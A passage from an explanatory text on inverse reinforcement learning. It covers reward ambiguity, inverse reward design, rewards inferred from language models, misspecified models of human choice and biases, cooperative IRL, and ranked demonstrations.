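On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (3 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0. Demonstrations on this floor therefore cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂, no matter how many the engineers collect. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves as intended, R₁ gives +1 for going right and R₂ gives +1 for going left. If the demonstrator's true reward is R₂ and the engineers infer R₁, the robot will go the wrong way at every step.

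Comparisons between recordings would avoid this particular failure. A person who sees the robot slide up and right in one recording and move straight right in another can say which is better. The answer would differ under R₁ and R₂. A demonstrator chooses only what to attempt, so demonstrations reveal only the average reward over the possible outcomes.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem is general. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any average value, some reward fits the demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that value. According to the thesis, the worst case is no better when the two environments are almost identical. But an algorithm biased toward simple or small rewards may avoid these worst cases. The squares of the values in the table add up to 6 for R₁ and 22 for R₂, so a bias toward small rewards would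 select R₁. R₁ is correct for most people who walk to the right on ice, but nothing in the demonstrations supports choosing it.

A chatbot that answers single questions is mostly safe from these failures, because nothing follows its reply. They are more serious for a model that runs commands and reads the results, since a software update can change what a command does.

### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

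Watching a demonstrator on a dry floor would show at once whether R₁ or R₂ was right. Amin and Singh developed this idea into a method. They separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the zero reward and the choice of units, from ambiguity that remains only because the experimenter has observed the demonstrator in too few environments.

In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that happens to lie on the way. The experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. Suppose the agent now goes to y, 4 steps away, instead of x, 11 steps away, and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no other rewards, the reward at y must be at least 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the reward at x.

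An experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs surprisingly few experiments. Amin and Singh's procedure has three steps:

1. Pair up the situations and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Repeat with the winners until only the best situation is left.
2. Find the worst situation in the same way.
3. For every other situation, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds after each answer, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

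Each experiment tests many situations at once. It takes about 20 experiments to estimate every reward on a grid of 100 squares to within 1% of the range between the worst and the best. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares and of the required precision. However, the method requires a perfectly rational agent and an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere, with any probability.

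Because real experimenters have a limited choice of environments, Amin and Singh proposed choosing next the one guaranteed to rule out the most rewards. They tested this on 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. The best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 points on at least one square. Adding mazes chosen by their rule was effective for identifying the reward.

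Earlier proofs had shown that as few as two environments can be enough to settle the reward if they differ in the right ways. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea closer to practice with a method that collects demonstrations in every available environment in turn, then collects more wherever the remaining uncertainty about the reward would do the most damage. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the engineer knows how strongly the demonstrator responds to reward. If the engineer misjudges that response, the result gains an error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

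This remedy suits a driving simulator, where the road surface is easy to change but a skilled driver's time is expensive. It could also work for the shop. When the refund system is down, an assistant who otherwise always offers a refund has to choose between B and C, and the choice shows which is better.

### Restricting the reward

Engineers can also remove ambiguity by considering fewer rewards. If the reward may depend only on the situation and the attempted action, R₁ and R₂ become one function, which gives 1 for trying to go right. Skalse and colleagues note that this restriction makes it impossible to move reward between the outcomes of an action. Fu and colleagues restrict rewards in a similar way, by letting them depend only on the situation.

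The restriction adds an assumption that can be wrong. A reward for trying to go right sends the robot right on the dry floor too. If the demonstrator cares about where the robot ends up, as R₂ describes, then the restricted reward leads the robot to choose the wrong action there, and the engineer no longer has any sign that the data were ambiguous.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

An alternative is to keep every reward that fits and give each one a probability. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this to rewards that people write by hand. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests a reward on maps with only grass and dirt, where it works well. The robot later meets lava, which the designer never thought about and the reward doesn't penalise.

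Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, in the environment the designer had in mind. It assumes that a designer with true reward r* is more likely to write down a reward r̃ if it leads to good behaviour in that environment:

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\ \propto\ \exp\big(k\,\mathbb{E}\left[r^*(\text{behaviour under }\tilde r)\right]\big)$$

Since the test maps had no lava, every reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot should treat them all as plausible. One way to approximate how plausible each reward is is to work out how a robot would behave on the test maps under the designer's stated reward, pretend that the designer demonstrated that behaviour k times, and run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations, with a larger k for a more reliable designer.

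The robot then needs a cautious way to use its uncertainty. Suppose each step costs 1 point, a 5-step route crosses one square of lava, and a 9-step route avoids it. Three extra rewards for lava are equally plausible:

| Reward for lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | +5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −15 | −9 |

If the robot maximises its average reward over the possible reward functions, it walks into the lava, just as it would with no uncertainty about the reward. Maximising the worst case makes it take the long route instead.

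The undetermined constant can change the robot's choice in this calculation. Adding 100 to both routes in the first row does not change which route that reward favours, but the worst case then never comes from that row, so the cautious robot chooses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each reward relative to a baseline. The baseline that worked best in their tests was the robot's average behaviour in the training environment.

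In simulation, robots that used this method avoided lava far more often than robots that followed the stated reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. The results were much weaker when the stated reward applied to a classifier's label for each square (grass, dirt or target). The method then had to find a reward on the raw measurements that reproduced behaviour planned from the labels, and work out how uncertain that reward was. Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even if it is valuable. If none of the rewards under consideration is close to the true one, the method can't be expected to work.

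*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines this approach with several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that has to work in all of them, and an algorithm infers the common goal behind these rewards.

### Rewards inferred from language models

With human demonstrators, nobody can check an inferred reward against the true one. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using language models as the demonstrators. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, by reinforcement learning to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so the researchers knew what the training had aimed for.

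They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. Each example paired a non-toxic text from the trained model with a toxic one from the model before training. The inferred reward was a single linear layer on top of the original model's internal representation of the text. Training this layer widened the gap between the two texts' scores, with a heavier penalty when the toxic text scored higher.

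The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. This is weaker evidence that the true reward was recovered than it seems, because the researchers had already sorted the examples by toxicity. Training new models on the inferred rewards is a better test. On a benchmark of naturally occurring prompts, the smaller model's probability of a toxic response was 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the true reward from the classifier and 6.2% after training on the inferred reward. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%, so even the true reward barely changed its behaviour.

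Eight of the 60 inferred rewards, all for the smaller model, were about equally accurate but had different weights. Some gave especially low scores to toxic sentences, while others gave especially high scores to harmless ones. Part of this difference may be a constant added to every score, which would not affect a policy trained on the reward. But accuracy on test sentences could not show which of the eight was closest to the classifier.

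*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, keeps the whole range of plausible rewards. It starts from a broad probability distribution over the reward weights and narrows it in five rounds, each with a fifth of the data. With Llama-3.2-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, the researchers trained policies on the average reward after each round. The policy trained on the first-round reward over-optimised it, avoiding toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent.

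Bou and colleagues attribute the first-round failure to a reward that the data had not yet determined. A shortage of data could explain the failure just as well, and more data of the same kind would fix a shortage but not partial identifiability. The distribution over rewards also narrows only within one family, weighted sums of fixed features. If the true reward lies outside that family, the distribution can narrow around a wrong one.

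## When the demonstrator is imperfect

To infer a reward, an algorithm needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how people choose. The ambiguity described in the previous section remains even when that model is correct. Misspecification is a separate problem that occurs when the model doesn't match how people really choose. More data can then increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong reward. Some mismatch is unavoidable. Skalse points out that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Perfect choice and the exponential rule are very simple models by comparison.

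### How a mistake becomes a preference

Suppose a commuter can drive home by a main road in 40 minutes or by a back road in 25, but doesn't know that the back road leads home. Over 20 trips, the commuter takes the main road 19 times and ends up on the back road once, after a wrong turn. An engineer assumes that each minute of driving costs 0.1 points, and that the commuter may also get a bonus b from using the main road. Under the exponential choice model, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the reward gap between the roads is the log of how often the commuter uses each:

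$$b-0.1\times(40-25)=\ln\frac{19}{1}\approx 2.94$$

This gives b ≈ 4.4, equivalent to 44 minutes of driving. A navigation system trained on the inferred reward would keep the commuter on main roads in any city, even where a side street would save 40 minutes.

The exponential model allows for mistakes, but only random ones, which become rarer the more reward they lose. The commuter makes the same mistake every day, so under the model each trip is further evidence that the commuter likes main roads.

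Procrastination is similarly hard to interpret. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that assumes people make only random mistakes can't distinguish these explanations.

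Assuming the wrong bias can be just as harmful. If an algorithm assumes the student is late because they overvalue short-term rewards, it may infer that they enjoy long nights of writing. An assistant trained on that reward might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

People also plan around their own weaknesses. One of Shah and colleagues' simulated planners takes a long and dangerous detour to avoid a small reward that would tempt it away from a larger one. Similarly, someone who finds cake tempting might walk home the long way to avoid a bakery, and an algorithm that doesn't account for temptation could wrongly infer that they dislike cake.

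### Many combinations of goals and planning fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate people's biases from their goals, so we can't correct for the biases just by inferring both from demonstrations. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and includes all the person's knowledge, skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

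Several pairs fit the commuter's usual route equally well:

| How the commuter plans | What the commuter wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly, but without knowing about the back road | To get home soon |
| Perfectly | To stay on the main road |
| By choosing the known route that serves their goal worst | To get home late |
| By habit, whatever the goal | Anything at all |

The third row is an instance of a general construction. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that does with each reward what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

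$$-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A rational person with reward R and an anti-rational person with reward −R therefore behave identically in every situation. Observing the commuter in more cities would not help distinguish them, although it can resolve the ambiguity that remains when the choice model is correct.

The fourth row shows that every reward is possible, since a planner that ignores its reward would behave the same way under any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how much this ambiguity matters by regret, which is how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's. For any policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible for any policy and reward.

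Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. The natural hope is that "sensible but ignorant of one road" is simpler than "perversely trying to be late". Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue in three steps that simplicity doesn't help:

1. A short program can apply a planner to a reward and get the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
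2. A short program can also turn the policy into an absurd pair. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Such pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. A pair that people would find reasonable has to include more than the policy does, such as exactly how strong each bias is and when it applies.

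The opposite pair (−p, −R) is also about as simple as (p, R), because it adds only two minus signs. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but the third step is less secure because it is a conjecture supported by examples. One example is anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a complete planner would have to contain such details. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the correct pair has the shortest program.

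### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. These assumptions concern what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable way to pursue it, so the researchers call them normative assumptions.

Shah and colleagues consider three assumptions that an algorithm could use. The first is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out a planner that changes arbitrarily from one trip to the next, but not the anti-rational commuter, who does as badly as possible by their own goals. The second is that people are close to optimal, which rules out the anti-rational commuter too. The third is that the engineer already knows what the person wanted in some tasks. If the engineer knows the commuter was rushing to a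 hospital on one trip, the commuter's route is evidence of how they plan, which the engineer can use to interpret the other trips.

Knowing how a person reached a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because that pair is unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

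If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But that works only if the program's variables represent what their names suggest, and nobody has a program with labelled variables that describes how a person thinks.

### How much error the inference tolerates

A choice model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, so the practical question is how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave exact conditions for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data:

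| Assumed choice model | Real behaviour that still reveals the best policies | Real behaviour that still reveals the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | Only perfect choice | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any in which the best actions are the most likely and every action is possible | Boltzmann choice with any amount of noise |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum-causal-entropy choice with any amount of noise |

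Suppose the shop assistant answering the customer with the broken kettle sends A, the best reply, 70% of the time. The assistant sends C, the worst, 20% of the time because C is quick to type, and sends B 10% of the time. A Boltzmann model then wrongly infers that C is better than B, but it still ranks A first. The commuter doesn't meet even the weak condition that the best action is the one taken most often.

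All three models fail if the engineer assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong effects of actions. In 2022, Skalse and Abate required the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward, but they supposed that small errors in either assumption would lead to similar policies. They tested this in a later paper by measuring how wrong the inferred reward could be.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and the choice of units. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

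Let f(R) be the behaviour that the choice model predicts for a person with reward R, and g(R) the person's real behaviour. For the two exponential models, the error never exceeds ε if and only if

$$g(R)=f(t(R)),\qquad d\big(R,t(R)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }R$$

where t is some function that changes one reward into another and d is the distance. In words, a person must always behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with nearly the same reward. The commuter behaves as the model predicts for someone who would give up 44 minutes to stay on the main road, so the error is large.

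A wrong discount factor can't meet this condition for any ε below 0.5, however small the mistake. To see how a small mistake can matter, suppose that a person can take 100 points now and lose 111.5 points one step later, or refuse and get nothing. The total value of accepting is

- 100 − 0.90 × 111.5 ≈ −0.35 with a discount factor of 0.90
- 100 − 0.89 × 111.5 ≈ +0.77 with a discount factor of 0.89

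A Boltzmann-rational person with a discount factor of 0.89 accepts about 68% of the time. An algorithm that assumes 0.90 infers that accepting is better by 0.77 points, but at 0.90 the person's true rewards make refusing better. The large gain and the large loss nearly cancel, so a tiny change in the discount factor can change which is bigger. With larger gains and losses, an even smaller error would reverse the preference. Skalse and Abate add that published estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably.

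They also prove that, for any continuous choice model, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to an almost complete reversal of the reward. For example, if reply A is better than reply B by 0.01 points, the exponential model predicts that a person sends A 50.25% of the time. If B is better by 0.01, it predicts 49.75%. The distance between these opposite rewards is 1, but no realistic set of demonstrations would tell them apart.

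This result is less alarming if the person hardly cares which reply to send, since the distance doesn't depend on how strong a preference is. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses very erratically would produce the same data.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They agree that the worst case is bad. When actions are continuous, as with turning a steering wheel, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person is unusually fond of the exact actions in the dataset but not of even slightly different ones. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

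Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where θ* is the list of numbers that defines the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred list, π* is the person's real policy and π̃ is the one the model predicts for the true reward. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error, measured by the KL divergence, then halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. Roughly, the condition requires that making an option more rewarding never makes a person turn away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. The condition seems natural, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates it.

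For a wrong discount factor, they limit the KL divergence to

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, γ̃ the assumed discount factor and γ* the real one. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is about 3.6. A model could have a divergence that large if it gave a probability of under 3% to an action the person always takes. The formula is therefore reassuring about the direction in which errors shrink, but it guarantees little about their size. It also contains R_max, which is why the example with gains and losses of over 100 points doesn't contradict it.

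The experiments are stronger evidence than the formula. In simulated grids, a demonstrator could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or cross dangerous ground to reach a goal worth more. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, and others underestimated the 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew steadily with the error in the choice model.

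Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumes skilled play would place the pad too close to where they crashed. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They mixed this policy with near-optimal play in varying proportions to get choice models of increasing accuracy. More accurate models led to more accurate estimates of the pad's position.

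Skalse and Abate criticise this work on three grounds. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is seldom true. They leave open how often log-concavity holds. They also measure error by the plain distance between the lists of numbers that represent rewards, so a very small reward counts as close to its opposite. Hong and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits.

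The two groups' results are compatible because Skalse and Abate describe the worst case over all rewards, while Hong and colleagues describe typical errors in small problems. Each of Hong and colleagues' tests had a single unknown number, either the value of a goal or the position of a pad. With so few possible rewards, the learned reward can't contain large gains and losses that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. A neural network that scores text can represent far more rewards, so the encouraging results from the grids and the game may not apply to it.

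### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. As the planner, they used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a probability for each move. When they knew the rewards for some maps, they trained the network to predict the demonstrator's moves on those maps. They then froze the network and, on the remaining maps, adjusted the reward until the predicted moves matched the demonstrator's. When they knew no rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

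They tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, each with and without random mistakes. The score is the reward a new policy earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

| What the network learned to imitate | Average score |
|---|---|
| An optimal planner | 67.0% |
| A planner with random mistakes | 79.7% |
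| The demonstrator, using known rewards for 7,000 maps | 89.5% |
| The demonstrator, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| The demonstrator, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts the result in the last row. The method had nothing to connect goals to behaviour, so it found rewards that helped predict the demonstrator's moves but were almost useless as goals.

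Learning the biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning method that assumed a near-optimal demonstrator, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact method also beat the learned planners on every biased demonstrator that made no random mistakes. But it failed on some of the noisy demonstrators, scoring under 9% on one whose only fault was random error. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, engineers would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists know about biases.

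### When mistakes reveal more than perfect behaviour

A mistake can even help reveal the reward if it is modelled correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver who plans only a few steps ahead and wants to merge into traffic. They considered four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed and other goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four. A more short-sighted driver did the same unless speed mattered a lot, and then went off the road to overtake.

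| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained about the reward | Similarity of inferred and true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Information here means the drop in uncertainty about the reward, and a drop of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 would identify the reward exactly. The most short-sighted driver provides about half of that, and the best planner provides almost nothing. The best planner's demonstrations have the same problem as the expert builder's perfect tower of blocks, which doesn't show what the builder would sacrifice for speed.

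Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. They found that demonstrators with seven of these kinds could reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational ones, if the irrationality was at the right strength and there was enough data. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. The researchers suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

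All of this requires the right model of the demonstrator's mistakes. When Chan and colleagues assumed that a biased demonstrator made only random errors, the result was sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the initial guess about the reward. But an approximate model was often good enough, since assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength usually worked better than assuming random errors. In the commuter example, the engineer would allow for roads the commuter doesn't know about, even without knowing which ones. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated demonstrators, though, and real people have several biases at once.

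### A demonstrator who knows they are teaching

People also depart from optimal behaviour on purpose. Someone showing a new colleague how to make coffee might open the cupboard with the spare filters, even though they don't need one. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can't account for this, because it assumes that the demonstrator is only trying to make coffee.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person and the robot as players in one game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the person has a reason to teach it. If the person wants coffee, the robot's goal is for the person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

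In one of their examples, a person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes many more. Each paperclip is worth θ points and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At first, it treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so paperclips are worth slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two paperclips. From this the robot can infer only that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each:

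| The person makes | Person's points | The robot makes | Robot's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gains 3.2 points by giving up 0.04. In this example, teaching works even if the robot expects ordinary expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same effect in a navigation task with two areas of high reward. An expert goes to the better one, which teaches the robot little about the other, so a teacher visits both.

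"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" concludes that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour when they know that a robot is learning from them. Teaching is therefore another possible source of misspecification. If someone opens extra cupboards to show a robot how to make coffee, an algorithm that assumes they are acting efficiently may infer that they enjoy opening cupboards. Similarly, a shop assistant who knows that a model will learn from their written reply might explain the refund policy in more detail than the customer needs.

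Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to consider what each action would mean under every possible reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. This made it possible to solve larger problems, in which the simulated person still taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting the person's actions as teaching.

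### The ceiling on human skill

A policy can outperform its demonstrator when the demonstrator's mistakes are random, because training with a low β makes the policy choose the best action more consistently. But this only makes the policy as good as the demonstrator at their best. For example, the Breakout recordings didn't include the best strategy.

Hard tasks also make the choice model less accurate. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that loses by force in eight moves. An algorithm that can calculate the loss, and models the player as able to do the same, will treat the move as evidence that the player wanted to lose. The harder the task is for the player, the more moves like this they make. Armstrong and Mindermann say that systematic errors and limited foresight restrict inverse reinforcement learning on any task that people don't find trivial.

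An early way to outperform an imperfect demonstrator was to rank the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from recordings of mediocre performance and information about which ones are better. *SLOT-V* (2022), a paper on robot motion, describes T-REX as adding up the predicted reward over each recording and training the reward function to give the better recording in each pair a higher total. This is close to how engineers fit a supervised reward model to comparisons, except that the outputs being compared come from demonstrators instead of the policy.

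If recordings show a robot running at 2, 4 and 6 kilometres an hour, ranked from worst to best, a reward function trained on them can give higher reward to faster running. Reinforcement learning may then find a way to run at 10. In tests on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX's policies did significantly better than every set of mediocre demonstrations they were trained on.

A ranking does not show where a trend should stop. If people rank letters of 50, 100 and 150 words from worst to best, the reward function may learn that longer is better and favour a letter of 2,000 words. A reward for length had this effect in the frozen PARED runs. Ranked demonstrations therefore work best when people always want more of the quality that increases from one demonstration to the next.

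Demonstrations can still help with tasks that nobody can do well, if they reveal a goal that doesn't depend on the demonstrator's skill. A beginner's chess games could show that the aim is checkmate, and a policy could then pursue checkmate far better than the beginner. A reward for playing the beginner's moves would hold the policy back. A discriminator that keeps training has the same effect, because it can identify a brilliant move as one that no beginner would make.

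If people can't do a task but can recognise success, they can compare the policy's attempts instead of demonstrating. Agents trained this way on the Atari game Enduro scored far higher than the human demonstrator. If a verifier can check the result, demonstrations only need to show the style people want. If people can neither do the task nor judge the result, they can only demonstrate easier versions, and the engineer has to hope that the same reward applies to the harder task.
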